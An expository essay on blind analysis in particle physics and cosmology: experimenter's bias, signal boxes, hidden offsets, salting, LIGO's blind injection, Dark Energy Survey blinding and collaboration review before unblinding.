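# Blind analysis and independent teams in particle physics and cosmology, and their use in checking automated research

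## How expectations bias a measurement

In a blind analysis, researchers hide a result from themselves, or hide the data that would reveal it, until they have fixed their method. This is meant to prevent experimenter's bias, an unintended shift of a result towards what the analysts expect or want. As a further safeguard, particle physicists and cosmologists have separate teams, sometimes with separate detectors, measure the same thing and compare their answers. Both practices were developed for human analysts, but they are now relevant to automated research because AI agents (language models that plan steps, run code and use tools to carry out a task) have begun to do their own analyses.

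### From collisions to a result

Barlow's *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* describes the template that most particle-physics experiments follow. Physicists first produce many instances of some process, often by making beams of particles collide. Detectors register each interaction or decay, called an event, and fast electronics keep the promising ones. Software joins the electronic signals into tracks and works out the particles' energies and directions. The analysts then apply cuts, which are rules that keep or reject events according to a measured quantity. Every set of cuts rejects some of the true signal and keeps some background, meaning events that look like the signal but have another cause.

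Analysts plot the events that pass the selection in a histogram. For the B⁰ meson, an unstable particle that can decay into two lighter ones, they use the energies and momenta of the two to compute the mass that a single parent would have had. Real B⁰ decays cluster near 5.28 GeV/c² (a unit of mass), on top of background events that don't cluster there. The bins around 5.28 are the signal region, the part of the data where the effect they are looking for would appear.

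Nearly all of these measurements rely on counts, which fluctuate. If physicists expect N events, the typical fluctuation is √N, so 100 expected events come with a statistical uncertainty of about 10. More data shrinks this uncertainty relative to the count, but does not by itself shrink systematic uncertainty, the possible error from the instrument, method or assumptions. Barlow recalls that an experiment in the 1950s and 1960s might collect a few hundred events, and statistical errors near 10% were much larger than other errors. Experiments with millions of events reduced statistical errors to about 0.1%, and systematic errors then began to matter a great deal. Estimating systematic errors takes judgement, which is one reason analysts' expectations can affect the result.

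### What five sigma means

One sigma (σ) is one standard deviation. In a search for something new, physicists calculate the p-value, the chance that background alone would produce an excess at least as large as the one seen. The p-value is not the probability that the established theory is right. Physicists convert it to the number of standard deviations above the mean at which the upper tail of a bell curve has the same probability. An excess of 3σ corresponds to a p-value of 0.0013, and one of 5σ to about 1 in 3.5 million. By the convention in *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019), physicists report 3σ as "evidence for" an effect and require 5σ for "discovery of" it.

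*The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) traces the 5σ rule, which is not derived from first principles, to a 1968 survey by the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld. Rosenfeld wanted to know why so many newly claimed particles had failed to reappear, and he estimated that his colleagues were inspecting histograms with at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. At that rate, chance alone should produce hundreds of 3σ bumps and several 4σ bumps a year, but a 5σ bump only about once in 35 years.

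The same reasoning separates local from global significance. Local significance applies to an excess at one chosen place, such as one mass. Global significance accounts for all the places where the analysts searched and would have taken an excess just as seriously. When the ATLAS collaboration at CERN announced the Higgs boson, it reported a local significance of 5.9σ and a global significance of 5.1σ over the range from 110 to 600 GeV, which means the global p-value was about a hundred times larger than the local one.

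The high threshold also allows for errors in the systematic uncertainties. Lyons (2013), in *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma*, points out that if analysts have underestimated a dominant systematic uncertainty by a factor of 2, their 5σ effect is really a 2.5σ effect. The p-value is then about 20,000 times larger. Lyons would prefer thresholds that vary with the search.

This arithmetic doesn't help if the person reading the histogram misjudges it. In his Nobel lecture, Luis Alvarez described GAME, a program written by G. Lynch that placed an experimenter's real histogram among a hundred others simulated from a smooth curve with no particle in it. The first experimenter to try it picked out two of the simulated histograms as significant and dismissed all the rest, including his own.

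### Three routes for bias

In their 2005 review, *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, Klein and Roodman argue that experimenter's bias differs from every other bias in that nobody can estimate its size. Physicists can measure a detector's miscalibration, or at least put an error bar on it, but they cannot do the same for the effect of their own hopes, so they can only try to prevent it. Klein and Roodman describe three ways this bias enters a measurement.

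Expectations can bias a measurement when an analyst tunes cuts while watching the result. Often an analyst could set a cut anywhere within a wide range and the measurement would be about equally sensitive. The result still varies between settings, because each lets in slightly different events. An analyst who can see the result can therefore choose a setting that moves it toward the value they expect.

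Small preferences add up quickly. Suppose that 2,500 events lie in the signal region, all of them background, and that the analysts apply ten cuts in sequence. Each cut should keep 90% of the events (its true acceptance, A = 0.9). Because the analysts watched the signal region as they chose the settings, each cut keeps on average 1% more events there than it should (A′ = 1.01 × 0.9 = 0.909). Klein and Roodman define the significance S as the number of apparent signal events divided by the square root of the expected background, which gives

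$$S = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{10}\frac{A'_i}{A_i} - 1\right)\times\sqrt{N\prod_{i=1}^{10}A_i}$$

where N is the 2,500 events at the start. The steps are:

- The expected background after ten cuts is 2,500 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 872 events.
- The typical fluctuation of that number is √872, or about 29.5.
- The accumulated bias is 1.01¹⁰ − 1, or about 0.105. The analysts therefore count some 963 events, 91 too many.
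- The apparent significance is 0.105 × 29.5, or about 3.1σ.

By the usual convention that is evidence for a particle, and there is no particle.

Klein and Roodman concede that an average bias of 1% per cut is not easy to reach. About 2,250 events should survive the first cut, with a standard deviation of 15, so a 1% gain there is a fluctuation of 1.5 standard deviations. By the tenth cut fewer than 1,000 events remain, and a 1% gain is only about one standard deviation. Analysts would have to tune hard, start from a lucky upward fluctuation, or work where a small shift in a cut changes the background a lot. The example shows how little bias per cut would be enough to create a false excess, but it is not an estimate of the bias in real analyses. The false excess disappears when analysts apply the same ten settings to new data, because the cuts never really favored the signal region. However,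 it can come back every time if each new experiment retunes its own cuts.

Expectations can also bias a result more crudely, when physicists judge events one at a time. A search for a very rare decay may end with only a few candidate events, or just one, and almost any event looks odd in some way if examined long enough, so an analyst can find a reason to keep it or discard it. Keeping it may create a signal, while discarding it makes the upper limit stricter than it should be. With no expected background, an experiment that sees no events can exclude a true average above 3 events at 95% confidence, while one that sees a single event can exclude only averages above about 4.7. Klein and Roodman call this selection bias perhaps the most dangerous kind.

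Robert Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge is a notorious case of choosing data points one by one. Millikan wrote that his paper covered every oil drop from 60 consecutive days. Jeng's *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* recounts that his notebooks contain further drops that he left out, many of them after he had calculated their charge. The equipment had plainly malfunctioned for some of these drops, but the only objection to a few was that the charge came out wrong.

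The last way expectations can bias a measurement is through the decision about when to stop looking for errors. Barlow describes an experimenter who compares the result with accepted theory or earlier experiments, looks for a bug if they disagree, probably finds one, and carries on until the agreement is acceptable. The bugs may all be real, but it is a mistake to stop because the result agrees rather than because the experimenter honestly believes that no substantial error is left. Klein and Roodman think this is probably the most common bias in their field. It also tends to work against discovery, because it shifts results towards what physicists already believe.

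Jeng gives the example of Nichols and Hull, who made the first quantitative measurement of the pressure of light and reported agreement with Maxwell's theory to within 1%. Bell and Green later found several mistakes in the calculation, including logarithms to the wrong base and errors in unit conversion. After these were corrected, the result disagreed with the theory by 10%. Jeng suspects that Nichols and Hull would have rechecked their work if the mistakes had moved their result away from the theory's prediction instead of towards it.

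### How strong is the historical evidence?

Measurements of the speed of light are the classic suspected case of this bias. Four measurements made between 1930 and 1940 agree with one another and lie about 17 km/s below the modern value of roughly 299,792 km/s. R. T. Birge, who reviewed these experiments in 1957, suggested that an investigator looks for errors until the result is close to the accepted one: "Then he stops!" Jeng reproduces a longer history by Henrion and Fischhoff, in which measurements cluster around one value for years and then jump to another, often many error bars away.

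Klein and Roodman tried a more systematic test. They took four quantities with long records (the lifetimes of the neutron and the short-lived neutral kaon, the mass of the Λ particle, and the ratio g_A/g_V from neutron decay) and compared each measurement with the published average at the time and with the 2004 average. They used χ² (chi-squared), which divides each measurement's distance from a reference value by the measurement's uncertainty, then adds up the squares. If the uncertainties are right and the reference value is true, χ² should be close to the number of degrees of freedom, which is roughly the number of measurements. The measurements were closer to the earlier averages, with a χ² of 131.2 for 83 degrees of freedom, than to the 2004 averages, with a χ² of 249.7 for about 82.

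The measurements lie closer to the values physicists accepted at the time than to the values they accept now. Klein and Roodman say the effect is not striking, and they chose the four quantities by hand. Even 131.2 is well above 83, so the measurements scattered around the old averages more than their error bars can explain.

Results can also agree too well. Klein and Roodman cite a set of measurements of the average B-meson lifetime with a χ² of only 4.5 for 13 degrees of freedom. *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics*, an earlier paper by Roodman, instead describes the quantity as the ratio of B-meson lifetimes, and puts the chance of so small a χ² at 1.5%. Overcautious error bars would also make results appear to agree too well, and Barlow complains that physicists often inflate a guess at a systematic error and call it "conservative". Henrion and Fischhoff examined measurements of the ratio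 between the absolute ohm and the ohm maintained by the US National Bureau of Standards, which should equal one. The results were so tightly bunched around one that the odds were 1 in 200. Overcautious error bars are a harder explanation to accept here, because physicists had made their error bars too small for the other constants Henrion and Fischhoff examined.

The main rival explanation is shared technique. If several groups use the same method and it has an unnoticed error, their results will agree with one another but miss the true value, whatever anyone hoped for. Klein and Roodman raise this possibility about their own data. *Not Normal* (2016), a study of how published measurements scatter, finds that physics results agree better when their publication dates are close, which either expectations or shared methods could explain.

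Golub (2023), in *Blind analysis in Physics experiments*, goes further and doubts that there is a problem for blinding to solve. The big shifts in Klein and Roodman's four histories coincide with large gains in accuracy, which Golub takes as a sign that physicists had changed their technique, not that they had been fooling themselves. Golub adds that blinding can obstruct the search for systematic errors and hide the unexpected, and illustrates this with a story from Klein and Roodman's review. Burton Richter's group was looking for a rare decay of the pion and put all its effort into reducing background, because an earlier experiment had set a limit of one in a million. After hearing that physicists at CERN had seen the decay at about one in ten thousand, Richter changed a setting and found a signal that the group could have seen on the first day. But the story contains no mention of blinding,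 and it was an expectation from an earlier result that misled the group.

Golub is right that the four histories cannot prove bias. Better evidence comes from cases like the measurements of the ohm, where everyone knew the "right" answer beforehand, and of the pressure of light, where someone could redo the calculation. These few cases establish that the bias happens, but not how often.

### Hiding the answer

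Frank Dunnington guarded against this bias long before anyone had statistics on it. In an experiment that Klein and Roodman date to 1932, he measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. The result depended on the angle between the electron source and the detector, so Dunnington asked his machinist to make that angle close to but not exactly 340°. He measured the true angle only after he had completed the analysis. Until then, he could make corrections without knowing whether they brought the answer closer to the value he expected.

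Alvarez proposed a similar method for a far more contentious claim. Quarks, the constituents of protons and neutrons, carry charges of one or two thirds of the electron's, and physicists had only found them bound inside other particles. *Stanford group shows apparent evidence for quarks*, published in Physics Today in 1977, reported that William Fairbank and his collaborators believed they had found fractional charge on two levitated niobium balls. By 1981 the group had published 39 measurements, of which 14 corresponded to the fractional charge of quarks, according to *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020). To calculate a charge from the raw data, the group had to make many decisions about corrections and about which runs to accept. Alvarez suggested that the computer add a random number to each charge it displayed and that the group subtract it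 only after making all those decisions.

Accounts differ on what happened next. Lyons (2016), in *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses*, writes that the group published nothing further on free quarks. Jeng, drawing on a book by Allan Franklin, reports that the group did carry out the blind analysis and obtained charges of +0.189 and +0.253, in units of the electron's charge, which fit neither the quark model nor any other major theory. A blog post, *The Strange Story of Free Fractional Charge* (2013), lists a 1988 paper by Fairbank and two colleagues on recent results of the search, which counts against Lyons's account. The post attributes the inconclusive outcome to a badly set up apparatus. Later experimenters searched much larger samples and found no fractional charges, and *Large bulk matter search for fractional charge particles* describes the Stanford results as not understood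 and generally not accepted.

Hiding the result protects only against unintentional experimenter's bias. Klein and Roodman say that it cannot correct deliberate bias or errors that come from the instrument or the general approach. A faulty calibration or a wrong model of the background shifts the answer by the same amount whether or not the analysts can see it. Klein and Roodman also know of no way to blind an analysis in which people inspect each event and decide whether to keep it. They regard independent analyses as a powerful way to catch mistakes, but a less direct defence against experimenter's bias than hiding the result, and see no obstacle to using both.

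## Choosing what to hide

Dunnington could hide his answer because it depended on a single angle that he didn't need until the end. Few modern experiments are that simple. Analysts have to study their data closely to find faults, and the same data may reveal the answer. Klein and Roodman therefore recommend hiding as little as possible. They sort the methods by what each one hides: the events where a signal would appear, the final number, the count of events, or most of the data set. Peiris (2014), in *Considerations in the Interpretation of Cosmological Anomalies*, gives the principle behind all these methods, that the value of a measurement contains no information about whether the measurement is correct. Analysts should therefore be able to work without seeing the value.

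### A hidden signal box

In a search for a rare decay, a small change to a cut can decide the result. In an example from Loer (2019), *Blinding Strategies for Dark Matter Searches*, moving a cut makes only a 2% difference to the share of real signal events that pass, but it determines whether both candidate events are kept or rejected. To avoid choosing cuts by their effect on the candidates, analysts can hide the signal region, or signal box, until they have fixed every cut.

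Klein and Roodman trace the modern use of blind analysis to E791, an experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory in about 1990. Its physicists were looking for a long-lived neutral kaon decaying into a muon and an electron, which established theory forbids. For each candidate pair, they calculated the mass of the parent particle, in the same way as for the B⁰ meson, and the pair's combined momentum at right angles to the kaon beam. This momentum should be close to zero if the kaon decayed only into a muon and an electron. A real decay would therefore fall inside a small rectangle on a plot of mass and momentum, and the physicists hid all the events in that rectangle.

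The E791 team also had to predict how much background the box contained. Much of it came from an ordinary decay into a pion, an electron and a neutrino, in which the pion turned into a muon in flight. The neutrino escapes with some of the energy, so these events mostly show too low a mass and lie outside the box. Physicists estimate the background inside a box from the data next to it, called a sideband. For example, if the strips on either side are each as wide as the box and contain 12 and 8 events, and the background changes smoothly, they would expect about 10 background events inside. The E791 team tuned its cuts on a sideband of events with too much sideways momentum. When it opened the box, it found no events, and it set an upper limit on how often the decay it was looking for can happen.

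Analysts hide a larger area than the signal should occupy because they may want to adjust the final box as they learn more about the background. They can shrink the box without having seen any of the events involved, but they can't extend it beyond the hidden area because they have already looked at the events there. Loer points out that hiding a larger area leaves less neighbouring data for estimating the background.

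Hiding the signal region suits a search in which physicists know where the signal would be and can estimate the background without looking there. *A note on blind technique for new physics searches in particle physics* (Chekanov, 2021) counts the search for the Higgs boson as a classic case. Earlier experiments had narrowed down the boson's possible mass, and the teams fixed their selections before they examined the signal region.

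Often only an agreement not to look keeps the data in the blinded region hidden. Chekanov thinks blinding works best when a technical team hides the region and other teams design the analysis. At the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's main accelerator, the same team commonly does both jobs and could look at the hidden data, deliberately or by accident.

Hiding the signal region can also conceal a fault. During one run of CDMSlite, a dark matter search, a source of clustered events suddenly appeared in the signal region. Loer notes that a team that had hidden this region would not have seen it.

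### A hidden offset

When the result is one precise number, analysts can work with all the data and disguise only that number. KTeV, a kaon experiment at Fermilab, introduced the hidden offset for this purpose. It measured ε′/ε, a small quantity that describes one way in which kaons break the symmetry between matter and antimatter. Expectations could easily have influenced the result. Two earlier experiments disagreed by about 2.5σ, theorists' estimates ranged from a few to about 15 ten-thousandths, and KTeV had to correct one of its ratios by roughly 10% and get it right to about one part in a thousand.

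KTeV's fitting program showed the analysts

$$(\varepsilon'/\varepsilon)_{\text{shown}} = \pm\,(\varepsilon'/\varepsilon) + C$$

where the program chose both the sign and the constant C at random and kept them secret. It drew C from a bell curve centred on zero with a width of about 60 ten-thousandths, far wider than the spread of the predictions.

Suppose that, in units of one ten-thousandth, the fit gives 20 and C is 47, and that the secret sign is minus. The screen shows −20 + 47 = 27. The analysts then correct a calibration, and the fitted value rises to 22. The screen now shows −22 + 47 = 25. They can see that the correction moved the result by 2, but not whether it went up or down. At the end they subtract 47 and reverse the sign, which gives 22. Neither step changes the uncertainty.

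KTeV had to remove the secret sign early because the analysts could not fully evaluate their systematic errors with it in place. They kept the constant until one week before they announced the result. A second offset can hide how a result changes when the analysis changes, but Peiris considers this unnecessary. The direction of those changes could have mattered for KTeV, since anyone who favoured the higher of the two earlier results might have welcomed every change that raised the value.

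The weakness of an offset is that anyone who can read the program's settings can recover the answer. Experimenters can instead have an outsider keep a number that the analysis needs. Klein and Roodman describe a 1985 test of Newton's law of gravity at the University of California at Irvine, in which the group measured the twisting force that several weights exerted on a balance. The group wanted to detect departures from Newton's law as small as one part in 10,000, but it knew the mass of one 43-gram weight only to 1%. Someone outside the collaboration kept the exact figure until the analysis was complete. The muon g−2 experiment at Fermilab hides the frequency of its clock in the same way.

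### When a plot gives the answer away

A number hidden by an offset in a table may still be visible in a graph. The BABAR experiment at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center had this problem when it measured sin 2β, the size of a difference in behaviour between B⁰ mesons and their antiparticles. Physicists expected a value near 0.7, based on other measurements.

BABAR produced the mesons in pairs. The analysts used the decay of one meson to identify its partner as a B⁰ or an antiparticle, and they recorded the time Δt between the two decays, which is negative if the partner decayed first. If sin 2β is not zero, the distribution of Δt is skewed in one direction for B⁰ mesons and in the opposite direction for antiparticles. The analysts had to inspect these distributions to check their fit, but they would have seen the asymmetry in an ordinary plot of the two curves.

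They therefore plotted a disguised time:

$$\Delta t_{\text{shown}} = \pm\, s\,\Delta t + \text{offset}$$

Here s is +1 for one kind of meson and −1 for the other. Multiplying by s reverses one of the two distributions, so that both lean the same way and nearly coincide. They would still lean to one side of zero, so the secret offset hides where zero is. The fit used the true times. BABAR also had to forbid the usual plot of the fitted curve over the data, because the smooth curve would have revealed the asymmetry. The analysts looked only at the differences between the data and the curve.

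By the third public result, BABAR's analysts had found a simpler method. They plotted both kinds of meson together, which cancels the asymmetry, and they knew from experience that this plot was enough to check the fit.

### False events and missing events

An offset cannot hide a count, because analysts can count the events themselves. Adding false events, removing real ones, or doing both can hide the true total. Unlike a hidden box, this method leaves the signal in view.

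The Sudbury Neutrino Observatory (SNO) in Canada both added events to its data and removed others when it measured the flow of neutrinos from the Sun for a second time. It had already published one value and wanted the new one to be independent of it. SNO detected the neutrinos through neutrons that they knocked loose in a tank of heavy water, so it needed to add neutrons from another source that looked the same. A muon from a cosmic ray also frees neutrons as it crosses the tank, and SNO normally discarded everything in the 20 seconds after each muon. For the blind analysis, it let through events from a short window within that time and kept the window's position and length secret. This added about as many neutrons as SNO expected from solar neutrinos. SNO also removed an unknown share of all events, between 20% and 40%.

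The removal mattered because analysts who know only that false events were added can tell that the true number is below their count. Suppose they count 3,000 events and theory predicts 3,200. They know the true number is below the prediction, and they may search harder for lost signal than for extra background. If an unknown number of real events is also missing, the true number could be above or below the prediction.

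Shortly before publication, SNO restored the missing events and removed the false ones. The result was 4.90 million neutrinos per square centimetre per second, well within the uncertainties of the earlier 5.09 million. The analysts could not have steered the second value towards the first, which makes their agreement stronger evidence.

Dark-matter physicists call adding false events "salting". Loer recommends it to counter the temptation to keep adding cuts until the signal region is empty. Removing events counters the opposite temptation, to loosen cuts that reject "too much" signal.

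The CDMSlite team salted the data from its third run by replacing some recorded events with false ones. The team estimated how many dark-matter events would correspond to the experiment's expected sensitivity, and a program replaced between one and three times that number. The team built the false pulses from calibration events and added real electronic noise. Events were numbered sequentially, so adding false events instead of replacing real ones would have left a gap or repeat that revealed them. Salting also requires a team to know what a signal looks like before the analysis starts. The detectors for the successor experiment, SuperCDMS SNOLAB, were too new for the team to know this, so it planned to open a quarter of the data first.

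ADMX, a search for hypothetical dark-matter particles called axions, injects false signals into the apparatus. Its operators see the data live and decide which frequencies to scan again, so their expectations could influence both the data they take and the analysis. A "Blindness Czar" chooses and records the false signals, and identifies most of them after the team has searched for candidates. About one every month or two stays secret until the team is ready to change the strength of the magnet, a late and costly test of whether a signal comes from axions.

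### LIGO's secret signal

Gravitational-wave physicists have used a false event to test a whole organisation. The LIGO collaboration, which runs two detectors in the United States, worked with Virgo, a detector in Italy. Before anyone had directly detected a gravitational wave, the analysts agreed that a few members could secretly add signals to the data and record in a sealed envelope which signals, if any, they had added. GWOSC's *S6 Compact Binary Coalescence Hardware Injections*, a public record of LIGO's sixth observing run, lists six blind injections and injection tests, the last on 16 September 2010.

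That day the detectors registered a strong signal like one from two merging black holes or neutron stars. According to LIGO, staff recognised it almost at once and alerted partner telescopes. The signal seemed to come from the constellation Canis Major, so it became known as the Big Dog. Teams spent months looking for an instrumental cause and found none, and they calculated that noise would produce such a signal about once in 7,000 years. The collaborations wrote a discovery paper, a separate detection committee checked the work, and the members voted unanimously that it was good enough to announce. On 14 March 2011, they opened the envelope and learned that the signal had been planted.

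The analysts found the signal, but they got its position wrong and mistook a neutron star and a black hole for two black holes. Within hours they traced both errors to the software that made the injection, which used an outdated model of the signal and had a sign error for one detector. Once they accounted for these bugs, their analysis recovered the right values.

The exercise tested steps that a hidden offset cannot test, including the alerts, the committee and the vote. It was a weaker test of restraint, because everyone knew that the signal might be false and that opening an envelope would show whether it was before any announcement. The secrecy also depended on trust. In a technical document, LIGO scientists describe these injections as "only blind by convention", since any member willing to break the rules could find traces of them.

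### A small part of the data first

Analysts can also develop their whole analysis on a small, open fraction of the data and then apply it unchanged to the rest. Any false excess created by tuning cuts on the open fraction then disappears in the rest, as it would in new data. This is the easiest blinding method to set up, and it doesn't require knowing where the signal is.

Opening only a fraction of the data protects against less than the other methods do. In Loer's example, two formulas describe a background equally well, and an analyst who picks the one that gives the expected signal will carry that bias into the remaining data. The open fraction must also be a fair sample. Klein and Roodman advise choosing it at random and, where detector conditions drift, choosing blocks of time instead of single events.

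Opening a larger fraction of the data gives a better estimate of the background, but it also gives any tuning more influence on the final answer. If an open tenth of the data contains no background events, the true average for that tenth could still be as high as 3, so the other nine tenths could contain an average of 27. Klein and Roodman suggest discarding the open part if it exceeds about 30%. LIGO discarded the 10% it had used to tune an early search for bursts of gravitational waves. The neutrino experiment MiniBooNE opened just 0.5% and combined this with a hidden box. Loer found no good rule for how large the fraction should be or how much salt to add.

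### Why cosmology needs other methods

The Dark Energy Survey (DES) has mapped galaxies over about an eighth of the sky. Its analysts measure how galaxies cluster, how the gravity of intervening matter distorts the shapes of more distant galaxies, and how those distortions line up with the nearer galaxies. All three measurements depend on the same properties of the universe, including σ₈, which describes how strongly matter clumps together, and w, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its density. If dark energy is a cosmological constant, w equals −1. Physicists want to know whether w is −1 and whether σ₈ agrees with the value from the Planck satellite, so analysts know which results would attract attention.

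*Blinding multiprobe cosmological experiments* (Muir, Bernstein and colleagues, 2020) explains why the methods of particle physics don't transfer easily to cosmology. Cosmological information is spread across the whole map, so analysts can't hide a signal region while they test the rest. If they disguise only one measurement, it will contradict the others. If they hide only the final parameters, anyone who plots a theoretical prediction over the measurements can see the answer. Hidden offsets had worked for supernova measurements since 2006, and blinding had become regular in studies of gravitational lenses, but the combined DES analysis needed a different method.

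Muir and colleagues change the summary data, the 457 numbers that describe the three measurements. They choose a reference universe with parameters Θ_ref and a secret shift ΔΘ. For each number d_i they then compute

$$d_i^{\text{blind}} = d_i^{\text{observed}} + d_i(\Theta_{\text{ref}}+\Delta\Theta) - d_i(\Theta_{\text{ref}})$$

The last two terms are theoretical predictions, and their difference is how much that number would change if the universe's parameters changed by ΔΘ. Adding the corresponding difference to every number moves all the measurements together.

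As a toy example, suppose a survey makes two measurements, which theory predicts to be A = 100σ₈ and B = 100σ₈². The true σ₈ is 0.80, so the survey observes A = 80 and B = 64. The reference value of σ₈ is 0.83, and the secret shift is +0.05.

- The predictions at 0.83 are 83 and 68.89, and at 0.88 they are 88 and 77.44. The amounts to add are therefore 5 and 8.55.
- The analysts receive A = 85 and B = 72.55. These imply σ₈ values of 0.850 and 0.852, which agree almost perfectly on a wrong answer.
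- If a fault had raised B from 64 to 69, the true data would imply 0.80 and 0.831. The blinded data would imply 0.850 and 0.881. The gap of 0.031 survives, so the analysts can still find the fault.

The small mismatch between 0.850 and 0.852 appears because B is not proportional to σ₈. It grows with the size of the secret shift and with the distance between the true universe and the reference one, and it disappears if either is zero. To check that such mismatches would not look like faults in a real analysis, Muir and colleagues simulated 100 sets of data, shifted σ₈ by up to 0.12 and w by up to 0.5, and measured how much worse the best fit became. They allowed χ² to rise by up to 30, about its normal random variation for data of this size, and all 100 sets passed. In a harsher test that also varied the calibration and other secondary parameters over wide ranges, 4 of 100 failed, but those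 four were much further from the reference universe than the real universe could plausibly be.

An analyst can easily break the blinding by running a list of zeros through the program, which returns exactly the amounts it adds. Muir and colleagues acknowledge that the method still needs trust and self-control. It also relies on a theoretical assumption, because analysts treat a conflict between two parts of the data as a sign of a fault, when it could mean that the standard model of cosmology is wrong. Dark energy was discovered because supernova data did not fit a universe without it.

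Abbott, Adamow and colleagues (2026), in *Dark Energy Survey Year 6 Results*, used this shift as the second of three layers of blinding. They first multiplied a measure of every galaxy's shape by a secret factor between 0.9 and 1.1, then shifted the summary data, and finally hid the values of the fitted parameters. They removed each layer only after the data had passed tests specified in advance. At the last layer, several tests failed, with problems involving one of the six distance groups of nearer galaxies. They reviewed most of the analysis but could not find the cause, so they left that group out. The tests then passed, and they looked at the result. Leaving the group out would have looked suspicious if they had known which way it moved the result. They later confirmed that it made no meaningful difference to the result.

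Other recent analyses hide the answer at different stages. *SBi3PCF* (2026), which uses only galaxy shapes, rescales the shapes in the catalogue, so the blinding carries through every later step. *DESI-DR1 $3 \times 2$-pt analysis* (2025) shifts the summary data. *Constraining baryonic feedback and cosmology from DES Y3 and Planck PR4 6$\times$2pt* (2025) only removes the numbers from the axes of its plots, which is the kind of weak blinding that Muir and colleagues wanted to replace.

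### The case against blinding

KTeV's secret sign is a fair example of Golub's complaint that blinding makes faults harder to find. Loer gives another example from PICO-60, a dark-matter detector. Its team hid the acoustic measurement that best separates signal from background, and so lost an early way to notice bad data. Klein and Roodman reply that a good method hides one narrow thing. They say that blinding slowed the work in their examples only because analysts checked more carefully before unblinding. KTeV supports them better than Golub allows, since the team kept the constant hidden after removing the secret sign. But Peiris's principle is too strong, because an impossible value is good evidence of a bug, and a hidden offset removes that warning until unblinding.

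Klein and Roodman take more seriously the objection that blinding can hide an obvious signal, as a hidden box could have in Richter's pion experiment. They answer that only some blinding methods carry this risk, and that a group exploring part of its data openly would have seen a signal as large as Richter's.

Chekanov's objection is harder to answer, because it concerns searches whose target is unknown. Physicists who look for new particles in pairs of jets (sprays of particles from a collision) don't know at what mass a bump might appear, so they can't choose a region to hide. Theory also predicts the background only to within a few percent, while the searches look for bumps at a precision of a few tenths of a percent or better. Opening a hidden region would therefore mostly reveal errors in the prediction. Chekanov would let analysts look at the data directly, as long as they use standard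 selections prepared by other groups and test any surprise thoroughly.

Klein and Roodman concede most of this. They agree that a hidden box doesn't work without a known mass, and that only dividing the data is readily available. They still think these searches need protection, because several past bumps turned out to be artefacts, and they ask experimenters to invent new methods. Chekanov also argues from history: physicists found the W boson, the gluon and the top quark without traditional blinding, and blinding has led to no unexpected discovery beyond the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles, in recent decades. This is weak evidence, because theorists had predicted all three particles and Chekanov admits that it is hard to know how many false discoveries blinding has prevented.

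Physicists also disagree about what happens after unblinding. Chekanov points out that no one would publish an extraordinary result without many further checks, and that analysts make those checks knowing the answer. Golub criticises the Irvine gravity group for publishing its blind result even though it had since improved the analysis. The group did publish the improvements later. Klein and Roodman ask authors to state which selections they added after unblinding, not to stop work or publish a result they know is wrong. Golub would rather rely on physicists' character, but honesty alone doesn't prevent unintentional bias.

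### A guide to the methods

| Measurement | What to hide | Who holds the key | How it leaks or fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare process with a known signature | A box around the signal region | Software, ideally under a separate technical team | Analysts can look inside; an unexpected background stays out of sight |
| One precise number | The number, behind a secret offset, or one property of the apparatus | A program with a secret setting, or an outsider | Someone reads the setting; a plot reveals the number |
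| A number that is visible in a plot | The number and the variable on the plot's axis | A program with secret settings | A fitted curve drawn over the data reveals the effect |
| A count of events | The true total, by adding and removing events | A program with secret settings | False events look different from real ones |
| A rare signal in a running detector | Which signals are false | One person or a small group | Records contain traces; injections use up running time |
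| A new particle of unknown mass | Most of the data | Whoever controls access to the data | Biased modelling carries over; a small open sample can miss backgrounds |
| Several linked cosmological measurements | The implied cosmology, by shifting all the summary data together | A program with a secret setting | A list of zeros reveals the shift; new physics can look like a fault |
| A search with a poorly known background | Possibly nothing, with selections from another group | No one | Expectations can influence the checks that follow |

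## Internal review, second analyses and unblinding

Hiding a result only helps if it stays hidden until the analysis is finished. Analysts who have waited a long time for their answer are poor judges of when that is, so large collaborations usually involve people who did not do the analysis in the decision.

### From internal note to publication

An analysis at a large collider experiment usually goes through the same stages, though their names and details differ between collaborations. The analysts first write an internal note, much longer than a paper, that describes the data, cuts, background estimates and uncertainties in enough detail for colleagues to check them. A working group of specialists in the same kind of physics discusses the note and can send it back if the method is unsound or the calibration is out of date. A review committee of members who took no part in the analysis then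 questions the team and can refuse permission to unblind. After unblinding, the draft paper goes to the whole collaboration. Everyone whose name will appear on it can object, for example to stop an overstated claim or point out a conflict with another group's result. The collaboration submits the paper to a journal after this review.

A claim in an internal note therefore needs much more checking before it becomes a collaboration's result. In April 2011, the abstract of an internal ATLAS note appeared on a physics blog. In the note, a few members of the collaboration claimed to see an excess of photon pairs like the one a Higgs boson would produce, but far larger than theory predicted. Physicists outside the collaboration debated the claim, although the note had not passed ATLAS's review. The excess did not survive in the larger data set that ATLAS released soon afterwards.

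Klein and Roodman think blinding makes this kind of review more effective, because it divides the work into phases before and after the answer is known. They suggest that a wider group, rather than the analysts alone, should approve the unblinding or at least be consulted. Reviewing the analysis before unblinding also protects against bias among the reviewers. A committee that already knows the answer is likely to question a surprising result harder than an expected one, which is the same mistake as looking for bugs only when the answer seems wrong.

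### Rules for opening the box

Reviewers can hold analysts only to conditions that exist before unblinding. The Dark Energy Survey's tests were such conditions, and they led it to drop one group of galaxies while the result was still hidden. The collaboration running LHCb, a CERN detector that studies particles containing bottom quarks, sets a similar condition for its comparisons of electrons and muons. Analysts must first measure ratios whose values they already know, and they may evaluate the unknown ratio only if those measurements match the known values.

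Collaborations also need a rule for what may change after unblinding. Lyons gives the unwritten rule that nothing should change before publication unless people would think you stupid for not changing it. His example is a dark-matter search in which every candidate event turns out to have arrived at midnight between the first Saturday and Sunday of the month. No sensible physicist would publish those events as dark matter just because the analysis had been blind.

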